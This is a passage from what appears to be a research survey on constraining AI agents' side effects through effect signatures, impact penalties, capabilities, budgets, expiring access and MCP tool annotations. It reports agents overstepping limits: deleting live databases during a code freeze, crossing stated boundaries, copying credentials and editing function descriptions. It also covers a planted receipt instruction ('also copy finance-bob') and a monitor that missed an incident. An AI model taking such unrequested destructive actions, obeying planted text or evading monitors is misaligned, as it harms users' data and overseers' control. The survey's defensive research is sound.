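Trofimov and Novikov identify four limits on what a runtime can guarantee when it can call tools but has no access to their inner workings. They derive the limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs for later work.

- After a call with an unknown outcome, the runtime can't finish or abandon the workflow while also ruling out duplicated effects, missing effects, orphaned compensations and residue. It can wait, but then the workflow may never end. The tool has to provide some way to establish what happened.
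- If two irreversible changes to the same thing conflict, there is no general way to repair the result. Something has to put them in order beforehand.
- Once an outsider has acted on an effect, reversing the effect doesn't reverse the outsider's action.
- The runtime can't guarantee that irreversible effects in several different tools will either all happen or all fail to happen. A crash between two of them leaves the job half done. The tools would have to cooperate, first by preparing their changes and then by making them final.

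A tool's developer can remove some of these obstacles, for example by letting the runtime check whether a payment went through. MCP's standard annotations, whose use Trofimov and Novikov also surveyed, don't fully express any of the features in the table's last column. An experimental addition to MCP gives the caller a reference number for checking on a job, but the number can get lost before it arrives, which leaves the runtime with no new way to check.

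Trofimov and Novikov compared six current systems for running agents. None dealt with all eight anomalies in the catalogue, and none controlled outsiders' reactions. Atomix had the broadest coverage. It holds effects back until a workflow is ready to complete and tracks which effects depend on others, but its protection against duplicated effects relies on assumptions about the tools.

Trofimov and Novikov acknowledge that the catalogue is incomplete. No catalogue could cover every way an outsider might react in an open world. They conjecture only that every loss of control their model can represent comes from uncertainty about outcomes, the structure of the workflow or interaction with others. Their model also leaves out some ordinary mistakes, such as booking a hotel in the wrong city, and tools that their developers wrongly declare reversible.

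### Do penalties need a list?

An impact penalty can reduce damage that nobody listed in advance, but it still needs something that registers the damage. In SafeLife, AUP reduced the damage to green patterns even though nobody had told the agent about them.

In the payroll program, suppose we measure relative reachability on Saturday, comparing the agent's state with the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. With the original nine-state description, archiving B on Friday still incurs no penalty.

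If the description also records whether the company paid its staff on Friday, there are 18 states. If the agent had done nothing, the company would have paid its staff, and the nine states that include the payment would be reachable. After the agent archives B, none of those nine is reachable, so the penalty is 9/18, or 1/2. The penalty for archiving A is still zero, so the agent now has a reason to archive A instead of B.

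The designer didn't have to know that the payroll program reads file B, because an agent with enough experience or a good simulator could learn the connection. This is an advantage over a signature, which would have to omit archiving B specifically. But someone still had to include the payment in the description.

Attainable utility preservation has the same requirement, because at least one auxiliary reward has to depend, directly or indirectly, on whether the company pays its staff. The random reward in SafeLife could depend on the green patterns because it came from images of the game that showed them. An agent that saw only a list of files on the shared drive couldn't form a reward that depended on the payroll.

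If two histories look the same to the agent, any penalty calculated from its observations is the same in both. For example, if the connection drops during a payment, the penalty is the same whether the payment went through or failed. If evidence turns up later, the agent may still learn from the penalty, but too late to prevent the damage.

Osogami gives this as a reason to regulate agents by their actions instead of the states they bring about. Developers know in advance which actions an agent can take, and the agent can observe its own actions directly. That argument favours signatures. However, Osogami thinks the main danger lies in long sequences of individually harmless actions, and proposes limiting how many steps an agent may take on its own. In the simplest version, regulators could allow T steps if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 steps have very low risk. This limit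 requires no list of consequences, but it would do little about the deleted home directories, since a single command can do that much damage. Osogami is mainly concerned with human extinction, which long sequences could more plausibly cause.

A more promising option is to have a language model estimate the impact. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* already allows any scoring function in place of AUP's learned values. Before the agent acts, a language model might flag that something may depend on a file of cryptographic keys, even if neither the file list nor the designer mentions the payroll program that uses it. This is probably a penalty's best chance of catching consequences that nobody specified.

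But the evaluator has to interpret the evidence correctly. Anthropic found that monitors designed to look for reckless behaviour in a model's reasoning would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An evaluator that accepts the agent's account without checking it can repeat the agent's mistakes.

Reactions are even harder to handle. An inaction baseline counts the supplier's response as part of the agent's impact, because the supplier wouldn't have acted without the offer. But to avoid the penalty, the agent has to predict that response before sending the offer. If it can, it may weigh the likely harm against the benefit, which a signature can't do. The agent also gains a reason to influence the supplier, the problem Turner called clinginess.

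### When the drive changes

The two approaches differ most clearly when something changes after the designer has finished. Suppose the company that runs the shared drive adds a button that shares a file with the public and starts deleting archived files after 30 days.

A signature that permits only archiving and restoring blocks the new button. The agent may then fail to complete a task, but the refusal leaves an error message that somebody can investigate. Under relative reachability with the original nine states, sharing file B incurs no penalty, even though strangers can now copy the keys, because the file is still on the drive and the agent can still archive or delete it.

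Neither approach accounts for the 30-day limit at first. The signature still declares archiving reversible, and it stays wrong until somebody edits it. The agent's learned estimates also still treat archiving as reversible. An agent that keeps learning may eventually discover that old archives disappear, but only after losing at least one file, which could be the one with the keys.

People's reactions can defeat both even if the drive itself doesn't change. A colleague might notice that B is missing, assume somebody has stolen the keys, and replace them on every system that uses them. Restoring B wouldn't undo that work. Neither the signature nor the nine states cover what colleagues might conclude from a missing file.

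An impact penalty can also make the harms it doesn't measure more likely, because it gives the agent a reason to prefer actions with less measured impact. If the agent can archive B but only delete A, the original nine-state penalty will favour archiving B, even if that stops the payroll. A signature that permits both actions wouldn't prevent this either, but it wouldn't reward the agent for choosing to archive B.

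## What limits harm done within granted authority?

An effect signature can be accurate and still permit a disaster. Deleting a stale log file and deleting the only copy of some cryptographic keys are calls to the same operation, with the same type:

delete : file → report ! {delete}

Both deletions belong to the declared set {delete}, so the soundness proof for ETAS by Tan and colleagues holds whichever file the agent destroys.

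Coding agents have deleted whole databases without being asked to. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, when changes to the software were forbidden. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI Incident Database's count of 1,206 lost executive records and at least 1,196 lost company records. In 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running a Claude model, erased PocketOS's live database and the backup stored on the same volume. Jer Crane, who reported the incident, wrote that it took nine seconds. *Overeager Coding Agents*, by Qu and colleagues, adds that there was no confirmation prompt beforehand.

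Research on access control offers little guidance on limiting this kind of harm. Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and found that none of those on access control or capabilities addressed harmless requests that lead an agent to do too much. Rashidi attributes this to the difference between what an agent is permitted to do and what someone wants it to do now.

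### The confused deputy

A related problem in security is the *confused deputy*, a program that somebody misleads, perhaps by accident, into using its authority for their ends. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users there could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory, because it kept statistics about its own use there, and the same directory held the company's billing file. One user gave the billing file's name for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

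The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and a file name doesn't specify whose permission should apply. Capabilities fix this by requiring the user to supply a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a user without one for the billing file can't direct the compiler to write there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks.

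An AI agent that obeys instructions planted in a document is a confused deputy. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe an assistant asked to summarise some expenses and send the summary to Alice, the user's manager. One receipt contains the words "also copy finance-bob". In their proposed model, which they have not yet tested in deployment, an effect includes the recipient as well as the action. The grant lists "disclose the summary to Alice", so the software refuses to send it to Bob. They prove that text the agent reads can never widen the grant. The text can still influence what the agent chooses to do within the grant, so if the grant lists both Alice and Bob, the agent may send Bob a copy because of the planted words.

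An agent that deletes the keys while freeing disk space has misjudged what the user wanted. Nobody has misled it, and it is acting for the user who gave it the authority. Passing capabilities doesn't prevent this, because the user has the right to delete the keys and gives the agent that right along with access to the rest of the drive.

### Overeager actions

Qu and colleagues call such actions *overeager*, and *Overeager Coding Agents* defines them formally. Let A be the set of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An operation is overeager if

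- it is not in A, and
- it either changes something or reads something on a list of sensitive items, such as passwords.

The set A is much narrower than the agent's granted authority because it depends on the request. In the untidy directory described earlier, the agent had permission to delete all five files, but A included only deleting the two trash files. Deleting the credentials backup, .env.old, was therefore overeager. Actions the agent considers but doesn't take never count as overeager.

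The benchmark has 500 scenarios covering 24 types of overreach. Each scenario sets traps, such as ".env.old is gone", and a run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one. Before admitting a scenario, the experimenters checked that an agent could finish the task without triggering any trap. They also tested it with cautious, moderate and overeager scripts, and kept it only if the cautious script triggered fewer traps than the overeager one. They logged shell commands and the agent's internal tool calls during each run, and compared the files before and after.

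About 7,500 runs covered four agent products and six models. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI let the agent carry on without asking, while OpenHands asks before continuing. With the three models that all four products shared, the first three products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, and OpenHands in 0.2% to 4.5%. The product mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6, for example, overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands.

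A person rechecked 50 runs and agreed with about three quarters of the cases that the automatic check had flagged as overreach. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, and the check caught every case of overreach that the person found. The absolute rates are therefore probably slight overestimates.

*SNARE*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, casts more doubt on the comparison between products. It ran the same four products with five models, 500 times for each pair, and 19.51% of the 10,000 runs were overeager. The rates ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. With Sonnet 4.6, which both benchmarks used, OpenHands went from best to worst:

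| Agent running Sonnet 4.6 | Overeager runs, *Overeager Coding Agents* | Overeager runs, *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

Unlike the earlier benchmark, *SNARE* directs more runs towards the scenarios that have caused the most trouble so far and adds pressure to the prompts or files. It also counts any net addition or deletion of files as overeager, even one the user would have accepted. OpenHands may leave behind extra files that the older rule ignored, though this is a guess. In both benchmarks, the product matters more than the model, but together they don't show that asking before continuing makes an agent safer. The *SNARE* rates measure how often testers can provoke overreach, which is more often than it happens in ordinary work.

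Some overreach in *SNARE* exposes credentials without deleting anything. In one scenario, the user asks for a database to be moved to a new format, and all four products opened a file of live credentials and copied them into their output. A signature that permits reading and writing in the project directory permits this too.

*SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested agents on 7,400 more routine tasks, such as completing a function, moving it to another file or deleting a named file. On the file tasks, with GPT-5 as the model, the agents smolagents and OpenHands deleted files they had not been asked to delete in 24% and 16.5% of cases. When asked to complete a function from its written description, the same two agents altered the description in 50.5% and 59.3% of cases. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2.2%.

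### Boundaries that the agent only reads

A designer could try to close the gap between granted authority and A by describing A in the prompt. Qu and colleagues tested this with 76 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether they included a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% reported earlier came from Claude Code running GLM-4.6. Removing the paragraph raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax M2.7.

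The size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers picked the 76 pairs by hand, and when they also varied other features of the scenarios at random, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A repeat of the MiniMax test without the paragraph gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

Qu and colleagues interpret the result as a warning to benchmark designers. They think an agent that is given the boundary matches its actions to the text instead of working out what the user wants. But the paragraph also tells the agent things it may have had no way to know, and a careful assistant would use that information. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

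In either case, the statement works only if the agent follows it. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave eight models security-testing tasks with a boundary that was stated in words but not enforced. They estimate that individual models crossed it in 13% to 66% of runs. Every task was impossible without crossing the boundary, so these figures are an upper limit on the rate when a permitted route exists. In the Replit deletion, the agent likewise broke a code freeze that the database did not enforce.

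An unenforced statement has one advantage over a signature, in that it can refer to meaning. The rule "Don't delete anything the team may still need" covers the keys without naming them, but a host program can't check it. To enforce a limit, a designer has to find something the host can check, such as a file name, a count or a deadline.

### Narrower footprints

The most direct remedy is to give the agent access to fewer things. A signature that permits deletion only in a scratch directory prevents the agent from deleting files anywhere else, even if it badly misjudges the request.

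*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and allows only the files and operations listed in a contract for the task. In scenarios with tempting but forbidden files nearby, an agent with full access broke the contract in every run. A fixed list of permitted tools reduced this to 82% of runs, an ordinary sandbox to 86%, and PORTICO to zero. The same contract defined what counted as a violation, so the zero shows only that PORTICO enforced it, and PORTICO would still allow anything the contract wrongly permitted.

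Restricting access reduced task completion in another set of 37 tasks, many of which required files beyond the initial list. The agent completed 97% of runs with full access, but only 21% with just the initial list. When it could request temporary access to further files already approved in the contract, it completed 87% and still never went outside the contract.

Wei and Xiong suggest narrowing the plan before the permissions. In their expenses example, the assistant could write the summary on the user's own device or send the receipts to an outside service. A signature that exactly fits the outside-service plan is still too broad, because the local plan doesn't need to disclose the receipts. Their model offers the local plan first and asks the user before using the outside service.

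Better tools can also help. Do and colleagues argue that the agents in their tests mostly understood their tasks but controlled their actions poorly. Giving the agents purpose-built tools and guidelines about common mistakes reduced misbehaviour by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands, and improved task completion. Their measure of misbehaviour includes faults such as invalid code, so the reduction in side effects alone may differ.

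Footprints are least useful when the task itself is to choose the resources. To protect .env.old with a footprint, someone would have to list the files the agent may delete, but deciding which files belong on that list is most of the work of tidying a directory.

### Limits on number and amount

An ordinary effect system records which operations a program may perform but not how often. A *graded* effect system replaces the set of effects with a quantity. To limit deletions, let n be the largest number of files that a piece of code could delete, and write

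Γ ⊢ e : τ ! n

A calculation has n = 0 and a request to delete one file has n = 1. The remaining rules are simple arithmetic:

- Doing e₁ and then e₂ deletes at most n₁ + n₂ files.
- "If e₀ then e₁ else e₂" deletes at most n₀ + max(n₁, n₂).
- Repeating e up to k times deletes at most k × n.

The compiler accepts the program if n is within the declared limit. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) traces this idea from the effect systems of Lucassen and Gifford to Katsumata's 2014 work on *graded monads*, which gave it a general mathematical form. The quantity can be something other than a count of operations, as long as it has a way to combine two amounts and a value for "nothing". *On Graded Monads, Distributive Laws and Costrong Functors* (2025) gives the example of a grade that tracks how many times a program uses a memory reference.

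These rules need a known k, but an agent usually decides when to stop calling tools, so in practice the software has to count during the run. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets and proposes types that make it impossible to leave the budget out of a program, but the program still enforces the spending cap by arithmetic at runtime.

Counting becomes harder when several agents share a task. If two helpers may each make one purchase, together they can make two. Wei and Xiong therefore keep one ledger for the whole task. Before any purchase, the ledger reserves the money and checks that

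reserved + spent ≤ B

where B is the budget. The check and the reservation happen as a single step, so two helpers can't both claim the last of the money. If the outcome of a purchase is unknown, the ledger counts the money as spent until somebody finds out. Wei and Xiong prove that spending then never exceeds B, provided the ledger is available and the accounts are honest. But an agent could split a goal into n tasks with a fresh budget for each and spend n × B, so they add a budget for the user across all tasks.

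In the trip example from the previous section, such a ledger would reserve €900 for the flight and refuse the €700 hotel, because only €600 of the €1,500 is left. To avoid buying a useless flight, the software would have to reserve the money for both before paying for either.

A limit caps the damage without steering the agent away from it. Suppose the agent on the shared drive may archive freely but delete only one file. The limit rules out only the state in which both files are deleted. The agent can still reach the other eight states, and in two of those the keys are deleted. A limit on gigabytes would be no better at protecting a file like .env.old, because credentials take up almost no space. Limits work best for resources like money, where the amount is a fair measure of the harm.

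### Authority that expires

An agent often needs access to something for only part of a task. Santos-Grueiro calls access that outlasts its purpose *lingering authority*. In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout option to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its tests, then finds that it also needs to edit a second file. PORTICO checks that the contract allows this and issues a *handle*, a temporary capability for that file. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle. Any later attempt to use it fails, even though the agent still remembers the file's name.

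Only events the agent can't fake, such as a test result from PORTICO itself or a decision by an authenticated person, can end or renew access. The agent's own announcement that it has finished the subtask has no effect.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both completed all ten runs of one test. PORTICO then refused all ten attempts to reread a file after access should have ended, while the other version allowed all ten. In six other cases, a model received misleading instructions to use old access to change files, alter version-control data or contact outside servers. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other version allowed them. The experimenter arranged these attempts, so the results show that expiry works but not how often agents misuse old access.

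Access that expires too soon can leave tasks unfinished. In supplementary tests on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, compared with all 42 when access lasted for the whole task. Under some contracts, access ended early or could not be renewed, and some models didn't request it again.

Making a permission expire limits how long an agent has to make a mistake, but offers no protection before then. On the shared drive, permission to delete could expire as soon as 10 GB were free. This would save the keys if the agent deleted the scratch data first, but not if it started with the keys.

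### Penalising harm

A harmful action and a harmless one can use the same operation on the same file at the same time, so footprints, limits and deadlines apply equally to both. *The Helpful Agent Problem* reports experiments on this case, in which two agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in shared software. Alice needs a change to a settings file that Bob owns. She is meant to ask a reviewer, who approves only changes that don't harm other teams, but the reviewer is unavailable. Bob has permission to edit the file and can make the change as a favour, but a careless edit may break a service that belongs to an absent team.

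Bob resembles a confused deputy because he uses his authority for Alice's benefit, but nobody has misled him. The agents share no reward and have no instruction to help each other. Across four models, 58.8% of the 12-task trajectories included at least one favour. Some tasks were traps in which the obvious edit would harm the absent team. On these, 43.7% of favours did harm, although a safe edit was always available. The rate ranged from at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to as much as 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

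The experimenters tried several rules with GPT-6-Luna. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours only from 86% of tasks to 61%, because owners still saw the requests in the shared channel and volunteered. About 44% of favours on trap tasks were still harmful, much as before. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended favours and the harm they caused, but left agents who needed help stuck. This rule amounts to a narrower footprint, stated in the prompt but not enforced by software. Cutting the owner's turns per task from 15 to 4 also ended favours, but only because the owner spent its few turns on its own work. When the experimenters then told owners to help, favours returned to 87%.

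The penalty test mentioned earlier used 20 trajectories of ten trap tasks each. A favour counted as harmful if the team's tests failed and then passed again once the favour was undone, a check that resembles the stepwise inaction baseline. A separate test used feedback without a penalty. When something broke, one version listed the files edited in the last round, and the other identified the exact change responsible.

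The published percentages imply these counts for the 200 tasks in each condition:

| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Harmless favours | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 | 43.9% |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 | 24.1% |
| Feedback listing edited files | 165 | 42 | 123 | 25.5% |
| Feedback identifying the harmful change | 174 | 36 | 138 | 20.7% |

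The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. It also reduced favours overall, so the agents who needed help completed fewer tasks. But harmless favours rose from 87 to 107, so the helping agents did not avoid harm merely by helping less. They also chose safe edits more often. A signature could not have made them do this, because Bob's permissions allowed both kinds of edit.

Feedback that identified the harmful change prevented harm about as well as the penalty did and led to more help. The test was small and used only one model, so the differences between the three interventions may not hold elsewhere. But the results suggest that the agents often did harm because they didn't know they were doing it, in which case information may be more useful than a larger penalty.

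Both methods relied on tests that the absent team's software had to pass. On the shared drive, someone would first have to write a test that checks whether the keys still exist. The agent could then learn from a failed test, but it couldn't recover the keys if it had deleted the only copy.

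## What does it cost to declare effects, and are the declarations true?

An effect signature limits an agent only if somebody has written it and it matches what the tool does. Writing signatures takes work, and detailed ones take more. Tool authors often omit signatures or write inaccurate ones, and the software that runs agents often ignores the signatures they do write.

### From four answers to a full proof

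TACIT, the system in which agents write typed programs, gives a rough idea of how much code it takes to declare effects. Odersky and colleagues wrote about 1,000 lines that every agent can share. Each of their customer-service domains needed a few hundred more, mostly function signatures that mirror the existing tool descriptions. Only the shared part requires expertise in Scala's capability types. An agent can help draft the rest, which a person reviews before any agent uses it.

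Other signatures take much less or much more work to declare. The table compares four levels of detail on the shared drive, where file B holds the keys.

| What somebody declares | Work involved | What it can prevent on the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Four yes-or-no hints per tool | 12 answers for the archive, restore and delete tools | Unapproved deletion, if the host program asks a person first |
| Kind and footprint | Up to one entry per file for each tool | Deletion of file B, if the author knows about B |
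| Capabilities in types, as in TACIT | About 1,000 shared lines and a few hundred per domain | Access outside a permitted directory, and leaks of classified text |
| Full behavioural specification with a proof | About 25 person-years for one operating-system kernel | Any departure from the specification, such as an archive tool that secretly deletes old files |

The three tools need 12 hints however many files the drive holds. If every file needs its own entry for each tool, a drive with 1,000 files needs 3,000 entries. One entry can cover a whole directory, but then somebody has to keep important and disposable files in separate directories.

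The last row refers to seL4, a small kernel (the core of an operating system) whose developers proved that its code does what its specification requires. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, estimates that design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years in total, including new research and tools. They think they could repeat the work in under 10. They compare this with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional high-level certification, which would come to about $8.7 million for seL4 and give less assurance. According to microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the same project, the correctness proof needed over 20 lines of proof for every line of C, almost all written by hand. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs, so the human effort needed is probably falling, but somebody still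 has to decide what the specification should require.

Even a full proof would not protect the keys, because no description of a tool reveals which files people need.

### Reading the code

Someone with access to a tool's code can work out its effects without relying on the author's description. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool whose description mentions only that it writes text to a file. The tool also records the size of the text in a metrics system, which could leak private information about a confidential project.

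The analyser searches a tool's code for calls to library functions with known effects, such as writing a file or opening a network connection. People have to label those library functions, but most tools use the same few libraries, so one set of labels covers many tools. The analyser produces a *synopsis*, a coarse list of everything the tool might do. The user's software refuses any call whose synopsis includes a forbidden effect.

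This method rejects too much if used alone. Like a compiler, the analyser can't tell which files a tool will write, so a policy that allows writing only in the project folder would rule out the tool. To avoid this, Adam and colleagues ask developers to wrap each such operation in a small sandbox that checks the actual file name. The analyser then looks for operations that developers forgot to wrap. In a preliminary test on a real tool server, it correctly verified the sandboxes and found effects that none of them covered.

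Developers no longer have to write the declarations, but they must add the sandboxes. If the tool runs on another company's computers, the server must also prove that it is running the code the developers analysed.

### Watching the tool run

Another option is to run a tool and see what changes. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, did this for 128 functions in a standard set of simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel service. They compared each service's state before and after every successful call. They classified the 79 functions that never changed anything as reads and the other 49 as writes. They called a write *idempotent* if repeating the call changed nothing further, and took its footprint to be whatever it had changed.

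Kovalenko and Redchych couldn't use the same method to measure which writes were destructive. Two people and two language models labelled the functions separately and agreed unanimously on 38 of the 49 writes. Both models counted overwriting a file as destroying data, for example, but neither person did. Kovalenko and Redchych classed a write as destructive if any of the four did, which gave 24 destructive writes. By this definition, Claude Haiku 5.5 made 201 destructive calls that the user hadn't requested, compared with 70 by one annotator's definition.

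Kovalenko and Redchych had labelled some of these functions by hand in earlier work, and they give the label "destructive" for moving a file as an example of a mistake. But their final list also labels moving a file "destructive", because one annotator pointed out that the file disappears from its old location.

In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models infer declarations for 100 invented tools. Each declaration, or *contract*, listed what the tool needed before it could run, what it produced, and how risky it was. Given documentation, the models identified the requirements perfectly on average. They scored 0.77 out of 1 on effects, losing points for both missing and invented ones, and chose the right risk label for only 67% of tools. When the best model also saw records of the state before and after successful calls, its score on effects rose to 0.98.

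Babu and Iyer then used that model's contracts to show agents only the tool they needed next. The agents completed 98.0% of their tasks, compared with 99.0% using correct contracts and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools. These completion rates are weak evidence that the inferred contracts list side effects correctly, because a contract that omits a harmful effect still leads to the right next tool if no task depends on that effect. The contracts also use a fixed vocabulary, so they can't include a hidden upload unless the vocabulary already has a term for it.

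Recorded runs can also miss rare effects. Thousands of runs on a half-empty archive would not reveal that a tool deletes the oldest file when the archive is full. Code analysis would find the deletion, but would report it even to users whose archive will never fill up. *AgenTRIM* (2026) combines both kinds of evidence with help from a language model. Babu and Iyer still want people to review the contracts of high-risk tools, because the risk depends on the user's intentions and the organisation's rules.

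### Asking the user

These methods can't determine that somebody needs file B. The user may know, but won't want to answer a question about every file. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh designed an agent that works out which questions are worth asking.

They describe the agent's surroundings as a list of *features*, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. A decision problem described this way is called *factored*. Any feature the agent has no instructions about stays off limits until the user gives permission.

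In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route would dirty a carpet. Two slower routes avoid the carpet, but each requires moving a box and opening a door. The slowest route goes around the boxes and only requires opening the door. To list the relevant features, the robot first plans as if it could change anything, and the best plan dirties the carpet. It then rules out touching the carpet and plans again, which adds the door and one box to the list. Ruling out further combinations adds a second box, after which further planning adds nothing new. A third box and another closed door don't appear in any of the plans, so the robot doesn't ask about them.

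The robot may still have more relevant features than it can ask about. If it can ask a single question covering k features, it chooses the set Q with the smallest value of

regret(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

C is the set of unknown features that the user would allow the robot to change, and Q′ is any other set of k features. The value u(Q, C) is how well the robot can do its task safely after hearing the answers about Q. Since the robot doesn't know C in advance, it picks the Q with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best alternative Q′.

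In the example of the shared drive with no archive, let u be 1 if the agent can free the space and 0 if it can't. If the agent can ask about only one file, either choice has a regret of 1, because the user might permit deleting only the other file. If it can ask about both, the regret is 0. A user who knows what the files contain will permit deleting A, which is scratch data, but not B, so the agent deletes A.

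The method is less useful when the agent must choose among many similar things. If deleting any one of 1,000 files would free enough space, all 1,000 are relevant, because each would be the best choice if the others were off limits. Planning can also become very slow, since in the worst case the number of plans doubles with each relevant feature. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete model of its surroundings and, in the basic version, that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider an agent that starts with no safe plan, and look for the fewest questions needed to find one or prove that none exists.

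### What a penalty costs instead

The designer of an impact penalty must also make choices, such as the baseline and λ, but the number of these choices doesn't grow with the number of tools. Each new tool needs its own declaration, whereas an agent with a penalty could learn about the tool by using it.

That learning takes training time and can do damage. In SafeLife, the AUP agent spent more than a fifth of its training on preparation, and an agent that learns about a delete tool by using it may lose some files. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) proposes learning from user feedback instead, or reshaping the environment so that the agent does less damage.

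Declarations are easier to share and correct than learned penalties. A tool's author can write a single declaration for all the agents that will use the tool, and anyone who finds a mistake can point to the line that needs changing. If an AUP agent deletes the keys because none of its auxiliary rewards depended on them, there is no such line to correct.

### Four optional hints

Sharing works only if authors write declarations that other people's software can read. In MCP, the standard for linking agents to tools, a *server* supplies the tools, and a *host*, such as a coding assistant or chat program, runs the model and forwards its calls. The server's author can attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool:

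| Annotation | Question | Assumed answer if missing | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No | Skip confirmation if yes |
| destructiveHint | If it makes changes, can they be destructive? | Yes | Show a warning if yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
| openWorldHint | Does it interact with an open-ended outside world? | Yes | Treat its output with suspicion if yes |

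A missing annotation defaults to the worst case, so it should make a host more cautious. A false annotation is more dangerous, because a server can declare a tool read-only when it deletes files. MCP's rules therefore require hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

A post on the Model Context Protocol blog says that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a flag was to a host that couldn't trust it. The developers compromised by calling the annotations hints and letting each host decide how much weight to give them. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing for firm guarantees.

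The hints also describe each tool in isolation. A tool that searches emails is more dangerous if the agent has another tool that can send data to strangers, but neither tool's annotations would show this.

### How many tools have annotations?

Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and queried every server that listed a remote address. They received descriptions of 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers. A single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools, so they also calculated the figures without it:

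| Share of tools | All | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Not read-only, with an explicit answer on destructiveness | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The largest publisher set all four annotations on every tool, usually to the same values, so the 74.0% overstates how many authors considered the question. The 12.9% is low partly because many tools only read data, which makes the destructive hint meaningless for them.

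*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) studied servers that people install on their own computers. Of 400 chosen at random, 195 started successfully, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. In a hand-picked set of servers, the figure was 41.5%, so samples of well-known servers probably make annotations look more common than they are. Of the servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on all of them and 122 had none.

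Neither survey checked whether the annotations were true.

### Who asks before a tool destroys something?

Yao, Yang and colleagues read the source code of both servers and hosts to find out what happens in practice (*When Neither Side Confirms*, November 2026). They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Language models did most of the labelling. Two people rechecked 60 tools and agreed with the models about how 58 of them handled confirmation.

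From a sample of 1,000 projects in the registry, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server. Given the limited sample, the true figure could plausibly be between 82% and 95%. About 70% have neither a confirmation step nor an annotation marking them as destructive, and 20% have only the annotation. Another 8.9% require a confirmation that the model can give itself, for example by setting "confirm" to true. In tests on five hosts, the experimenters asked the model to delete a note with such a tool, and it supplied the confirmation every time. Fewer than 1% of destructive tools require a person to confirm.

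Of 41 popular open-source hosts, 32 forwarded tool calls by default without asking the user for approval, including 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 toolkits for building agents. On 39 of the 41, marking a tool as destructive did not change whether the host asked.

Some server developers expect the host to ask for confirmation before a destructive call. One mapping server skips its own confirmation by default because its developers assume that hosts already check these calls. A database server requests confirmation before deleting a database if the host can pass the request to the user, and otherwise deletes it without confirmation.

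The model could also read the annotations and be more careful. Kovalenko and Redchych added them to the function descriptions that eight models saw, without telling the models to use them, and found no measurable change in performance. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. The models also rarely asked permission. Across 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six with the user's agreement to every such call, even when a simulated user was available to answer.

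### The price of asking more often

Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each host and calculated how often a person would have to approve a call. They then repeated the calculation for three possible changes. These are the results for the 25 applications:

| Rule | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses the call | User has to approve a harmless tool |
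|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
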